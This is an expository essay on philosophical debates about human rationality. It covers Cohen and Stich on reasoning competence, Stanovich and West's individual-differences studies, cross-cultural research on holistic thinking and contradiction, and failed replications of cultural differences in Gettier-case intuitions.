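Cohen's distinction between competence and performance comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Chomsky hypothesized that each speaker has an internal set of rules, inaccessible to introspection, that determines which strings of words are sentences of the speaker's language. Stich uses the sentence "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing" to illustrate how performance can fail to reflect these rules.

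Most people take the sentence "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing" for gibberish, but it follows the rules of English. Suppose he wanted a car, and the car cost $20,000. We could then say "What $20,000 would buy in Germany was amazing." Replacing "$20,000" with "what the car cost", and then "the car" with "what he wanted", gives the original sentence. Readers reject it because they can't keep track of three unfinished clauses at once.

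Linguists don't conclude that English speakers have a faulty grammar, and it is hard to see how they could, since the speakers' own rules determine what counts as English. Cohen thinks of reasoning the same way, so for him a student who fails Wason's selection task is like a reader who rejects the sentence about Germany.

In his 1985 paper, Stich uses Cohen's comparison between reasoning and language against him. A Korean speaker's linguistic competence differs greatly from a French speaker's, and an Oxford don's differs somewhat from an Alabama sharecropper's. Stich argues that reasoning competence might vary just as much. He finds only one reason in Cohen's work to deny this, a brief suggestion that reasoning competence may be innate. Stich replies that only research can settle whether people share the same reasoning competence.

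Linguists can accept variety among languages because nobody needs to know which one is correct. But if people's intuitions about reasoning support different theories, Cohen has to say which theory gives the norms. He could take the relativist view that each person's competence is right for that person. Stich objects that if a stupid inference accords with someone's competence, we should conclude that the competence is stupid too.

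Alternatively, Cohen could count the majority's competence as correct. But people may have several different competences, none shared by more than a small minority. Even if there is a majority, it may be wrong, since most people probably ignore regression to the mean. Majority rule would also have the odd result that a successful campaign to teach statistics could change the rule about regression from incorrect to correct.

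Cohen also gives "competence" a different meaning from Chomsky's. For Chomsky, competence is something in the speaker's head, and linguists infer it by finding what best explains the speaker's behaviour, given what they know about memory and attention. Stich points out that evidence of this kind could show that someone's mind contains a bad logic. Cohen excludes this possibility only by defining competence as an idealisation of the intuitions from which he also derives the norms.

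### Whether everyone could learn the correct rules

Cohen answered in a symposium on Stich's book, and Stich (1991) quotes and replies to that answer in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*. Cohen allows that people might reach different stable views about ethics or politics, but not about inference. He says that everyone "with an intellectual conscience" believes they could, at least in principle, teach anyone else the correct rules. He adds that although people may value different possible worlds, "there is only one world to be known".

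Stich concedes in his reply that showing someone reasons fallaciously is difficult, and that he might be wrong about any particular fallacy he ascribes to people's competence. But he is puzzled by the claim that he *must* be wrong every time. He complains that Cohen doesn't explain what he means by "in principle" or distinguish teaching from changing minds with drugs or surgery. Taken literally, Cohen's claim covers people with advanced dementia and children with severe intellectual disabilities, and Stich thinks it is plainly false of them.

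Those cases are less damaging than they seem, because Cohen's original thesis concerned normal adults. A bigger problem is that people can learn rules they didn't already have. A Londoner can learn Korean, but this doesn't show that she had a Korean grammar all along. Stich argued in 1985 that education can improve competence, much as a child from Liverpool can learn to talk like an Oxford don. So successful teaching supports Cohen only if he can show that the teacher just draws out a rule the student already has.

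Stich found the remark about one world harder to answer. He suspected that Cohen was "on to something", and admitted that he didn't know what his own relativism about reasoning implied about the world. But the remark also causes trouble for Cohen, because the way dice fall would count against the gambler's fallacy even if everybody found it intuitive, a situation Cohen says is impossible.

In *Without Good Reason* (1996), Edward Stein disputes the third step of the argument. He grants that norms might come from reflective equilibrium, but distinguishes the narrow kind, which uses only rules and judgements about inferences, from the wide kind, which also uses philosophical and scientific theories. Cohen needs the narrow kind, so that the norms and the competence have the same source. Stein thinks the wide kind is the more plausible source of norms. A statistician's knowledge of why tall parents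 tend to have somewhat shorter children is a good reason to adopt the rule about regression, but it is no evidence that the rule is part of untutored people's competence. A theory of the norms can therefore differ from a theory of people's competence, and whether that competence is rational becomes an empirical question.

Cohen could insist on narrow equilibrium, but his norms would then ignore much of what people have learned from studying chance, and it is unclear why anyone who wanted to reason well should follow them.

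### Whether the same people make the errors

Defenders of human rationality can attribute a wrong answer to a momentary slip, a limit on what the brain can compute, the experimenter's use of the wrong norm, or the subject's different understanding of the question. In *Individual differences in reasoning* (2000), the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West set out to test each of these explanations using the differences between people. In the debate published as *Mind, rationality, and cognition* (2017), Stanovich complains that the set of explanations is "too large" and that people use it without principle.

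If errors are only momentary slips, a student who makes one on a logic problem should be no more likely than anyone else to make one on a statistics problem. Stanovich and West gave university students several reasoning tasks and compared the scores with each other and with the students' results on the SAT, the American university admissions test. One study had about 180 students and another had about 530. The table gives the correlations with the SAT, where 0 means no linear relationship, 1 means a perfect one, and a positive number means that students with higher SAT scores reasoned better by the usual standards.

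| Task | What the student had to do | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | Judge whether a conclusion follows, even if it is unbelievable | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Selection task | Choose the cards that could break the rule | 0.39 | not used |
| Argument evaluation | Judge an argument without relying on one's own opinion | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Statistical reasoning | Prefer a large survey to one vivid story | 0.35 | 0.38 |
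| Covariation | Use all four numbers in a table of causes and effects | not used | 0.24 |
| Hypothesis testing | Avoid changing two things at once | not used | 0.22 |
| "If only" thinking | Not condemn a decision because a better outcome is easy to imagine | not used | 0.21 |
| Outcome bias | Judge a decision by what was known at the time | not used | 0.17 |
| Combined score | | not given | 0.55 |

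Performance on the tasks also correlated, at about 0.25 to 0.40. Stanovich and West conclude that momentary slips explain little of the gap between people's answers and the usual norms.

Their conclusion depends on students being equally prone to slips. Suppose half of a class lose concentration at random on 10% of problems and the other half on 50%. A student who fails one problem then has a 43% chance of failing the next, compared with 24% for a student who gets the first one right. So a student's errors can be correlated even if every one of them is a slip. The selection task provides better evidence of a systematic cause, because students who fail it mostly choose the same wrong cards, whereas random slips should produce scattered mistakes.

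Limits on what people can compute explain some of the rest. With a correlation of 0.55, SAT scores account for about 30% of the variation in the combined score. Yet some students with modest SAT scores solved each problem, while in the top quarter of Stanovich and West's students by ability, 56% committed the conjunction fallacy about Linda and 82% failed an ordinary selection task.

After Stanovich and West controlled for ability, the errors were still correlated with each other. They were also correlated with students' answers to questionnaires about thinking style, such as how willing they were to consider evidence against their own views. *Heuristics and biases* (2014) reports that the effects of ability and style depend on each other. Even the most able participants who were not very inclined to reflect solved few of the probability problems in which a tempting answer conflicted with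 the correct one.

### Whether understanding leads people to the usual norms

Cohen would object that all these scores are valid only if the experimenters' norms are correct. Stanovich and West answer with a principle from Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky that the better people understand a good rule, the more readily they accept it. Researchers can apply this principle by explaining the arguments to people, or by comparing people who are likely to understand a problem well with those who aren't.

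The comparison of SAT scores supports the usual norm for the Linda problem. Of 150 students, the 121 who ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" averaged 82 points lower on the SAT than the other 29. On a selection task about travel destinations, the 17 students who chose correctly averaged 1,270, while the 97 who made the choice that Oaksford and Chater defend averaged 1,195. The gap was much smaller for the rule about beer and drinking age, where most students chose correctly.

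Stanovich and West explain this pattern by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. One is fast and automatic and relies heavily on context, while the other is slow and deliberate and can override it. Both lead to the same cards when the rule is about beer, so ability matters less. On the abstract task they lead to different cards, and able students are more likely to override the tempting answer. If this is right, Cohen chose his evidence badly, because "immediate and untutored" judgements come mainly from the fast kind of thinking, and good reasoning sometimes means rejecting them.

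But the principle gives a strange result for another problem. One person in 1,000 has AIDS, and a test detects every case but also wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of people without it. How likely is it that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has AIDS? Among 1,000 people, the test will correctly identify one and wrongly identify about 50, so the answer is about 2%. Stanovich and West found that students who answered over 90% had *higher* SAT scores than those who answered under 10%. When they gave students an argument for the 2% answer, the students' answers did not shift strongly towards it.

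They suggest that the usual norm may be the wrong one for such problems. That is hard to accept here, because the person in the question was chosen at random and counting the cases settles the answer. The able students may have misread the question. The pattern partly reversed when Stanovich and West removed the phrase "false positive rate", which some students may have taken to mean the chance that a positive result is false. So able people can agree on a wrong answer, and their agreement is at best weak evidence for a norm.

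Several critics rejected the principle altogether. *Normative and prescriptive implications of individual differences*, a commentary published with the paper, holds that norms rest on "analysis, not consensus", and that differences between people can show only where education might help. Another commentary, Hardman's *The understanding/acceptance principle*, finds little evidence that the principle can decide between rival norms. The principle's record on rules of choice is mixed too. Slovic and Tversky's own arguments didn't persuade most people to follow Savage's principle. In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) found that people who were good with numbers and inclined to reflect still made the choices that Allais had predicted, and still changed their choices when the same outcomes were described as losses instead of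 gains.

Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting “ought” from “is”*, go further and object to psychologists measuring thinking against norms at all. Psychologists could describe how people answer the AIDS question without marking the answers, but a doctor who has to tell a patient what a positive test means still needs to know which answer is right. *The intersection between Descriptivism and Meliorism in reasoning research* (2014) defends a compromise in which researchers keep norms as benchmarks but don't assume that everyone who gives the standard answer reached it by careful analysis.

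### Differing competence or differing performance

Stanovich and West's correlations can't settle whether people differ in competence, because "performance" covers so many factors. SAT scores might partly measure how much a student can hold in mind, and questionnaires about thinking style might partly measure motivation. Cohen can then say that everyone has the same good rules, but that some people lack the memory or the inclination to use them.

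A better test is to make a problem easier without teaching the rule and see whether people then follow it. People violate the conjunction rule much less often when they count cases and can compare the two groups. Stanovich and West found that asking about frequencies also greatly reduced the differences between more and less able students. Most people therefore seem to have the rule but fail to apply it to the Linda problem, as Cohen would expect.

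Regression to the mean is a better candidate for a rule that many people lack, since they leave it out even when they explain their predictions. *Rethinking Rationality* describes the view that the correct rules for some problems are "hard to acquire and hard to use", and that people don't pick them up spontaneously as they do their native language. On that view, a statistician has a competence that most people don't.

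Research on fast judgements raises another problem for Cohen. Psychologists usually assume that able people do better because they override bad intuitions. Thompson, Pennycook and Trippas (2018) tested whether able people have different intuitions to begin with. They gave people problems in which a stereotype and the statistics supported different answers, and told them each time which of the two to use. People with greater cognitive capacity found the statistics harder to ignore than the stereotype, even when they had to answer quickly. People with less capacity found the stereotype harder to ignore.

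Schooling may explain this, since a rule can become automatic with practice. But competence would then be partly acquired and would vary between people, as Stich had argued. Cohen could reply that only the more able group's intuitions reflect the competence everyone shares. He would then need a reason to trust that group's intuitions over the other group's. He couldn't say that they agree with the correct norms, because on his account the norms come from the intuitions.

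## Evidence that reasoning differs between cultures

If people's intuitions about good inference depend partly on their schooling, people who grew up in different societies might differ even more. In his 1988 paper, Stich asked whether human reasoning is more like digestion, which works much the same way in everyone, or like language, which a child learns from the people nearby. He suspected that we have reasoning processes of both kinds, but admitted that the evidence was "both fragmentary and very difficult to interpret".

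Stich's arguments against charity and reflective equilibrium require only that people could reason differently, but real examples would strengthen his case. They would show that people can reason in very different ways and still recognise each other as having beliefs. They would also make it a practical question which way of reasoning is best. If we reason as we do only because of where we grew up, and could learn to reason differently, we need some justification for continuing to reason as we do.

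Much of the later evidence came from Nisbett, who had attacked reflective equilibrium with Stich. In 2001 Nisbett, Kaiping Peng, Incheol Choi and Ara Norenzayan brought together several dozen experiments, mostly on students. They argued that East Asians tend to think holistically, attending to an object's surroundings and relationships, while Westerners, particularly Americans, tend to think analytically, attending to the object itself and the rules and categories that apply to it.

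### What people notice, group and explain

In one experiment, Japanese and American participants watched animated underwater scenes and described what they had seen. The two groups mentioned details of the main fish equally often, but the Japanese made about 70% more statements about the background. When the experimenters later showed a fish against a different background, the Japanese found it harder to recognise, while the change made no difference to the Americans.

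Attending to the surroundings helps with some tasks and not others. When students had to say whether a rod was vertical while ignoring the frame around it, East Asians made more errors than Americans with similar maths scores. But when participants saw pairs of shapes on a screen and judged how strongly the shapes were correlated, Chinese participants' confidence in their judgements matched the actual correlations more closely than Americans' did. The Americans relied too heavily on the first few pairs.

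Experimenters studying categorization showed people a target drawing and two groups of four similar drawings, then asked which group the target was more similar to. The drawings in one group closely resembled each other and the target, while those in the other looked less like the target but all shared one feature with it, such as a curved stem. Most Chinese and Korean participants chose the group with the overall resemblance, and most European Americans chose the one with the shared feature. Asian Americans were evenly divided, which suggests that upbringing matters more than ancestry.

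The groups also explain behaviour differently. When Americans discussed mass murders, they talked almost entirely about the murderer's instability and other bad traits, while Chinese participants also considered the circumstances. In another experiment, people read a political essay whose writer had been assigned a side, and many still took it to show the writer's real opinion. Some participants first had to write such an essay themselves, which made the Koreans much more cautious about inferring the writer's opinion but had no effect on the Americans.

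Koreans were more prone to a different mistake. Participants read about a kind and religious student who was late to give a sermon when he came across a man asking for help. Koreans and Americans who didn't know what happened next both thought there was about an 80% chance that he would help. The experimenters told other participants that he hadn't helped, and asked what chance they would have given beforehand. The Americans still said about 80%, but the Koreans said about 50%. People who can always think of circumstances that would explain an outcome may too easily believe that they would have predicted it.

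### Claims that seem to conflict

Evidence about contradictions matters most to the dispute about charity, because Quine, Davidson and Dennett all thought that an interpreter should be very reluctant to attribute contradictory beliefs to people. In *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (1999), Peng and Nisbett argued that Chinese people often look for some truth on both sides of an apparent contradiction, while Americans try to decide which side is right.

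They found that about 12% of the proverbs in a Chinese collection contained an apparent contradiction, such as "Too humble is half proud", compared with under 3% in an American one. They also gave several tasks to 32 Chinese and 34 American graduate students in the natural sciences, all living in Michigan. In two of the tasks, the students had to say how to resolve everyday conflicts, and in a third they had to choose between arguments.

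| Measure | Chinese | American |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed both sides and sought a compromise between mothers and daughters with different values | 72% | 26% |
| Did the same for a conflict between studying and having fun | about 50% | 12% |
| Average number of choices, out of four, that favoured a holistic argument over a logical one | 2.22 | 1.56 |

The first two differences are large, but someone who thinks that mothers and daughters are both at fault hasn't accepted a contradiction.

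One of the logical arguments in the third task came from Galileo. If heavier objects fall faster, as Aristotle thought, then a heavy object tied on top of a light one should fall faster than it would alone, because the pair weighs more. But the light object should also slow the heavy one down, so the pair should fall more slowly. Since it can't do both, Aristotle was wrong. The holistic argument for the same conclusion was that Aristotle had ignored wind and weather.

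A student could prefer the argument about the weather without thinking that one object can fall both faster and slower than another. The Chinese students also chose the logical arguments nearly half the time. The difference between the groups is substantial, at about 0.6 standard deviations, but it is a difference of degree, and both groups were small.

Peng and Nisbett's final experiment was larger, with 136 students in Beijing and 102 in Michigan. Some read one claim on each of five topics, and others read two claims that seemed to conflict. In one pair, a sociologist reports that smoking is correlated with being thin among female college students, while a biologist says that heavy doses of nicotine often make people overweight. The students rated how much they believed each claim, from 1 to 9.

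Both groups agreed about which claim in each pair was more plausible. Americans who read both claims believed the more plausible one *more* strongly than those who read it alone. Chinese students who read both believed the more plausible claim less strongly and the less plausible one more strongly. Judging from the test statistics, each of these changes was very roughly half a standard deviation. Peng and Nisbett think both groups made a mistake, because neither evidence against a claim nor evidence for a more plausible rival should make the claim more credible.

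A charitable interpreter can defend each group to some extent. The Americans may have assumed that the opposing claim was the other side's best, and a weak objection is reassuring if there is no stronger one. The Chinese students may have looked for a way both claims could be true, and so thought of circumstances that made the unlikely one more believable. For example, they may have supposed that thin students smoke to stay thin and that only very heavy smokers gain weight.

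Peng and Nisbett acknowledge that the claims in their experiment "were not true contradictions". The experiment therefore shows how people respond to claims that appear to conflict, but not whether anyone will accept both a claim and its denial. If anything, the students who tried to reconcile the claims understood their logical relation better than those who assumed that one must be false.

### The record of replication

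*Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010) reviews ten years of research and concludes that many studies replicated and extended Peng and Nisbett's core finding. But it describes that finding as a difference in how much people see the world as contradictory and constantly changing. This is a difference in beliefs about the world, and people can disagree about how much things change while following the same rules of logic.

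More direct tests have been less favourable. Mercier and colleagues (2015), in *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?*, revisited two of Peng and Nisbett's experiments, added a new one, and did not find the expected differences between Chinese and French participants. Van der Henst and colleagues, in *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context*, found that Japanese and French participants both favoured their own opinion when someone else contradicted it. The Western participants in both studies were French, so Americans might still be unusual, but that would not be a difference between East and West.

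The results on categorisation look more reliable. When asked to group objects, Chinese participants are more likely to pair a notebook with a pencil, by relationship, and Americans to pair it with a magazine, by category. Krein (2009) reports six measures of reasoning style from 379 young people in Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States, and the categorisation task showed the predicted difference. *Western researchers can and should be accessing Eastern samples* (Wang, 2023) reports a successful replication, with 3,535 people, of an experiment using this kind of task.

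The broad theory of holistic and analytic thinking had less support when researchers tested it in more countries. Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the geography of thought across 11 countries*, gave 993 university students tasks such as finding a simple shape hidden in a complex one. They had registered their plans in advance. The countries differed, but not in the way the theory predicts. Taiwan was the only East Asian country among the 11, and the tasks tested perception, so we can infer little from this result about how Chinese and American students respond to arguments. But it is evidence against dividing the whole world into holistic and analytic cultures.

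Some of the remaining differences may come from language. When Nisbett's group tested bilingual Chinese speakers, those from mainland China and Taiwan grouped words by relationship less often in English than in Chinese, though still more often than European Americans did. People within one country can also differ. In the United States, Orthodox Jewish boys had more trouble separating an object from its surroundings than secular Jewish boys, who had more trouble than Protestant boys, even after researchers controlled for general intelligence.

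Cultures also change. In *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how people explain behaviour and think about themselves. If they are right, results from Chinese students in the 1990s may not apply well to Chinese students today.

### Different rules or different habits

Even a reliable difference could have several explanations. People might follow different rules of inference, use the same rules in different situations, or understand the task differently.

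The results on logic suggest that Koreans and Americans share the same rules of reasoning. Students from both groups did equally well at judging whether abstract arguments were valid. The Koreans did worse only on valid arguments with implausible conclusions, which they were more inclined to reject. After learning that all birds have a certain artery, Koreans were also more convinced that eagles have it than that penguins do, presumably because an eagle is a more typical bird. European Americans found both inferences equally convincing, but they showed the same bias as the Koreans when the experimenters drew attention to how typical each bird was.

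In a study of shopping, East Asians and Americans chose between three products, one of which was a compromise between the other two. Both groups chose the compromise about equally often until the experimenters asked them to give reasons, after which the East Asians chose it more often and the Americans less often. The two groups seem to have differed less in what they wanted than in what they thought was a good reason. In *Dimensions of Holistic Thinking*, differences between Indian, Hong Kong, North American and British participants disappeared after a preliminary task that encouraged a particular way of thinking.

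These results weaken Stich's comparison with language, because a hint from an experimenter can't make a Korean speaker start speaking French. But the differences still matter, because someone who knows a rule and rarely uses it will often reach different conclusions from someone who uses it all the time, and we can still ask whose habits are better.

Schooling can affect how people understand a task. Science News' *Cultures of Reason* describes the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria's interview with an Uzbek nomad. Luria told him that all bears in the North are white and that a friend there had seen a bear, then asked what colour it was. The man replied, "How should I know? Ask your friend who saw the bear."

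He may have been unable to draw the inference. He may also have thought it wrong to vouch for something he hadn't seen, or doubted that a stranger could know the colour of every bear in the North. Researchers could test this more charitable interpretation, and later research supports an explanation of this kind, because people with little schooling can do nearly perfectly on such problems once they agree to reason from the premises alone.

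### Contradiction in classical Chinese texts

It is harder to test whether someone really accepts a contradiction. Peng and Nisbett illustrate the Chinese view with the remark that a student is, in many ways, not a student, as many graduate students who teach will know. This is true only because such people are students in some respects and teachers in others, so the remark is not a real contradiction. Similarly, Walt Whitman's line "Very well then I contradict myself" is not taken as evidence that he had a special American logic.

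An interpreter can nearly always remove a contradiction by finding some difference in meaning, so the evidence that reasoning differs between cultures depends on when the interpreter should stop looking. Scholars of ancient Chinese philosophy have argued about this for decades. Nisbett and his colleagues trace modern East Asian attitudes to a philosophical tradition that sometimes involved "even insisting on the contradiction among premises". David Hall and Roger Ames argue that Chinese philosophers relied on analogy more than logic and had little interest in making their statements consistent. They think it ethnocentric to read the texts as if consistency had been a goal.

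The *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Daoism, says that "ultimate happiness is without happiness". This seems to support the view that reasoning differs between cultures if it is read as a contradiction, but Wim De Reu takes it to mean that the highest happiness contains none of what ordinary people call happiness. He reads it this way because the author has just said that he finds true happiness in non-action, which ordinary people greatly dislike. This reading is charitable, but the text also supports it well.

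The philosopher Gongsun Long, who defended the claim *baima fei ma* (literally "white horse not horse"), is a harder case. In a chapter of Hung and Lane's *Rationality* (2017), W. C. Leong compares two interpretations of the claim. Christoph Harbsmeier thinks that Gongsun Long meant something true by a sentence that sounds false. For instance, looking for a white horse isn't the same as looking for a horse, because a black horse would do only if you were looking for any horse.

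Chad Hansen follows the principle of humanity and asks what reasons Gongsun Long could have had for claiming that a white horse is not a horse. The later Mohists, another school of the time, discussed compound terms such as "ox-horse", which covers all oxen and all horses. If "white-horse" works in the same way, it covers all white things and all horses, and so doesn't mean the same as "horse". Hansen thinks the claim is false but that Gongsun Long could understandably have believed it.

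Neither interpretation implies that he believed some horses are not horses. According to Leong, his contemporaries couldn't refute his argument, but they had no doubt that its conclusion was unacceptable. If they had been comfortable with contradictions, they could have agreed that a white horse both is and isn't a horse.

Other ancient texts show people relying on consistency. The modern Chinese word for contradiction, *maodun*, means "spear-shield" and comes from a story in the *Han Feizi* about a man selling both. He boasts that nothing can withstand his spears and that nothing can pierce his shields. Someone asks what would happen if he used one of his spears on one of his shields, and he can't answer. The *Mozi* argues against fate by pointing out that bad kings brought chaos and good kings then restored order, though the times and the people were the same. A modern reader can follow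 this argument without any special logic.

T. M. Lee, in another chapter of Hung and Lane's book, accuses some defenders of a special Chinese logic of arguing in a circle. They infer the special logic from contradictions in the *Zhuangzi*, then reject consistent readings for ignoring that logic. Others argue that the *Zhuangzi* must be inconsistent because it had many authors. Lee replies that most Wikipedia articles have many authors too, but we still read them as consistent until we find a conflict. Even if we knew that a text contained contradictions, we would have to interpret it to find them.

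Leong's own argument has the opposite problem, because its conclusion doesn't depend on what the *Zhuangzi* says. He says that charity "necessarily imposes our norm of rationality on the target text", and concludes that no philosophical tradition can have a significantly different norm. Stich complained about this kind of argument. Leong does allow an interpreter to ascribe particular contradictions to a text after making sense of most of it, but not a different way of reasoning throughout.

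Lee's approach is better because the interpreter starts by assuming that a text is consistent but may later give up that assumption. If every consistent reading fails, the interpreter can identify which sentences conflict and then consider whether the author had a different logic. The evidence from the *Han Feizi* and from Gongsun Long's critics suggests that ancient Chinese thinkers objected to contradictions, though it could have shown that they did not.

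Unlike historians, psychologists can question the people they study. They could ask a participant whether a statement and its exact denial are both true, in the same sense and at the same time, and what she would expect to happen if they were. But Peng and Nisbett asked students in Beijing and Michigan only how strongly they believed each claim.

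## Evidence on whether judgements about knowledge differ between groups

Peng and Nisbett also did not ask the students whether they thought their way of responding was good reasoning. People who form beliefs in the same way can disagree about whether it is a good way to reason. For example, two people may both consult their horoscopes before every decision, though one admits this is silly and the other thinks it wise. Winther (2013), in *Collected Papers, Volume 2*, quotes Stich's suggestion that if cultures can vary in how people reason, they can also vary in "the evaluative concepts used to assess reasoning".

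Differences in how groups evaluate reasoning would be a particular problem for Goodman and Cohen, who derive the rules of good reasoning from people's judgements. If people in two towns reason differently but judge reasoning alike, these methods yield one set of rules, which some of those people are breaking. But if everyone in one town feels that a horoscope is a good reason for a belief, and everyone in the next town feels that it isn't, philosophers in the two towns could apply the same method correctly and reach opposite rules. A visitor couldn't use the method to decide which rules to follow.

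When Stich made this argument in 1990, he used imaginary people, and some critics doubted that such people were psychologically possible. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) looked for real examples. They studied epistemic intuitions, spontaneous judgements about whether someone in a described case knows something or is justified in believing it.

### The stolen Buick

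From Plato until the middle of the twentieth century, the dominant view was that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples, and philosophers now call similar stories Gettier cases. Weinberg and colleagues used one in which Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that the Buick has been stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob's belief is justified and true, but it is true only because Jill happened to buy another American car. Most philosophers say that Bob doesn't know that Jill drives an American car.

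Weinberg and colleagues asked undergraduates at Rutgers University whether Bob "really knows" or "only believes" that Jill drives an American car. Of the 66 students with European backgrounds, 26% said that he knows, compared with 57% of the 23 East Asian students and 61% of the 23 students with family origins in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh. The researchers had expected East Asians to differ because Nisbett's group had found them more inclined to classify things by overall similarity, and Bob's situation closely resembles ordinary knowledge.

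Another case involved a reliable belief held without reasons. A falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right, though he is unaware of this. He comes to believe that it is 71 degrees in his room, and it is. Most students in both groups denied that he knows this, but 32% of 189 Western students said he does, compared with 12% of 25 East Asian students.

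The gap shrank to 35% versus 25% in a version where scientists sent by his community's elders had rewired the man's brain. It seemed to reverse in a version where a meteor had given everyone on an island the same ability. Weinberg and colleagues suggest that East Asians are more sensitive to whether a community shares or approves a way of forming beliefs. But only ten Western students judged the island version, two of whom said that the man knows.

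Most of the non-Western groups were small too, and the paper's probabilities make its evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. For the East Asian result about the Buick, the appendix gives 0.006, which is the chance of getting exactly this split if the groups don't really differ. The usual test also counts every other split that is at least as unlikely, which gives about 0.010. The same correction raises the figure for Charles from 0.020 to 0.038.

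Both results still pass the conventional threshold of 0.05, but another result doesn't. It comes from a story about a man at a zoo who correctly identifies a zebra, though he couldn't have told it from a cleverly painted mule. Half of the South Asian students and 31% of the Western students said that he knows it is a zebra. The p-value for this difference rises from 0.05 to 0.13.

### Attempts to repeat the result

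The paper helped start experimental philosophy, in which philosophers use the methods of psychology to study philosophical questions. Many philosophers took the cultural difference as established and argued about what followed from it. For more than ten years, nobody reported trying to repeat the experiments.

Hamid Seyedsayamdost then gave the Buick story to students at the London School of Economics (LSE) and to people online. Kim and Yuan, in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, gave it to students at Yale, including more than three times as many East Asians as in the original study. The table shows how many people in each group said that Bob really knows.

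| Study | Western | East Asian | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weinberg and colleagues, Rutgers | 26% of 66 | 57% of 23 | 61% of 23 |
| Seyedsayamdost, LSE | 15% of 79 | 27% of 41 | 15% of 34 |
| Seyedsayamdost, online survey | 23% of 75 | 22% of 36 | too few to compare |
| Seyedsayamdost, Harvard website | 17% of 193 | too few to compare | 47% of 15 |
| Kim and Yuan, Yale | 14% of 58 | 15% of 82 | not compared |

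In the three later samples that compare East Asians with Westerners, a combined 19% of the 159 East Asians and 17% of the 212 Westerners said that Bob knows. These figures are very hard to reconcile with the original 57%. The South Asian visitors to the Harvard website did differ from the Westerners, but there were only 15 of them, and Seyedsayamdost had changed the cars in their version to a Toyota and a Honda.

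The result about Charles didn't replicate either. In Seyedsayamdost's two samples, 16% and 28% of East Asians said that Charles knows the temperature, compared with 24% and 29% of Westerners. Seyedsayamdost also didn't find the differences Weinberg and colleagues had reported between people who had been to college and people who hadn't.

Assimilation to Western habits of thought doesn't easily explain the answers of the East Asians at Yale. Among those whose first language wasn't English, 84% said that Bob only believes, almost the same as the 87% among native English speakers. The Rutgers students were also living in the north-eastern United States, yet they alone answered differently. In a follow-up, *Cross-cultural Convergence of Knowledge Attribution in East Asia and the US*, Kim and Yuan again argue that the two populations agree.

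### Gettier cases around the world

In *Knowledge, intuition, and culture*, Stich accepts that the original study "could not be replicated". He describes two larger projects he worked on with the philosopher Edouard Machery, in which people answered in their own languages. In their story, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is late home from work. He phones a hospital, hears that a Mary Jones has arrived after a car crash, and rushes out to see her. That patient is a stranger with the same name, but his wife is in a different hospital after a heart attack. Participants had to say either that Paul knows his wife is in hospital or that he feels he knows it but doesn't actually know.

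In the first project, 245 people understood the story and thought Paul's belief was justified. Of these, 90% denied that he knows (86% in the United States, 88% in India, 91% in Japan and 95% in Brazil). The word "actually" might have influenced people to choose that answer, but only 7% chose the corresponding answer in a story about ordinary knowledge, so its effect can't have been strong.

The second project covered 23 countries and 18 languages. Of the 2,081 people who passed the same checks, 80% denied that Paul knows. The only site where a majority didn't deny it was a Bedouin community in Israel, where there were only 12 participants and the researchers had practical problems. Elsewhere the figure ranged from 67% in France to 99% in Guangzhou. These differences don't follow the line between East and West, since Japan, at 76%, fell between France and the United States, which was at 90%.

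Philosophers in the Indo-Tibetan tradition discussed roughly similar cases as early as the eighth century, and they too concluded that the person lacks knowledge.

Other stories produce much less agreement. Stich mentions an experiment in which most American participants attributed knowledge in several Gettier cases where philosophers typically deny it. In 2024, another team reported testing three stories on 4,724 people in 19 regions. Participants were 1.86 times as likely to attribute knowledge in an ordinary case as in a Gettier case, though this difference varied by story. The difference was far greater in Machery's four-country project, where people attributed knowledge about nine times as often in the ordinary case as in Paul's case.

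Stich thinks people everywhere may have a concept of knowledge that requires something beyond justified true belief. He distinguishes three possibilities for this extra condition. It might be the same in every culture, or each culture might adopt one of a few innate options, as some linguists think languages do with rules of grammar. Or cultures might be free to develop many different conditions. One story can't settle which is right, because two different conditions could both imply that Paul lacks knowledge.

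Stich is inclined to reject a single universal condition, partly because people within one country disagree. For example, a third of the French participants said that Paul knows. That seems too many to explain by carelessness, since the researchers had already excluded people who misunderstood the story. But disagreement among French people doesn't show that cultures have different concepts.

### Wording and order

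Some philosophers object that quick survey answers are the wrong evidence, and that people might agree after long discussion. Weinberg and colleagues replied that the outcome might depend on which examples came up first. In 2008 Weinberg and two other philosophers reported that the order of examples affected judgements about Charles. People's agreement that he knows the temperature averaged 3.2 on a five-point scale if they had just read about someone who made a lucky guess, but 2.4 if they had just read about a clear case of knowledge.

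Later researchers tested this with 1,626 people and found averages of about 3.5 in both conditions. But when they asked another 740 people for a yes or no answer, 57% of those who had first read about the lucky guess said that Charles knows, compared with 41% of those who had first read the clear case of knowledge. So the order of the stories may matter when people have to give a definite answer, but the effect isn't consistent enough to show that such judgements are generally unstable.

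### Knobe against Stich and Machery

The philosopher Joshua Knobe argued in 2019 that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across groups, citing 30 studies with 12,696 participants. Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accuse him of cherry-picking. They list 100 studies that report differences by culture, gender, age, personality or another characteristic, and say these had over 40 million participants in total.

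That total means very little, because 39.6 million of it is the number of decisions people made in a single online experiment about moral choices, not the number of people. Stich and Machery themselves call the total "rather misleading" and say that excluding the three largest studies leaves about 93,000 participants.

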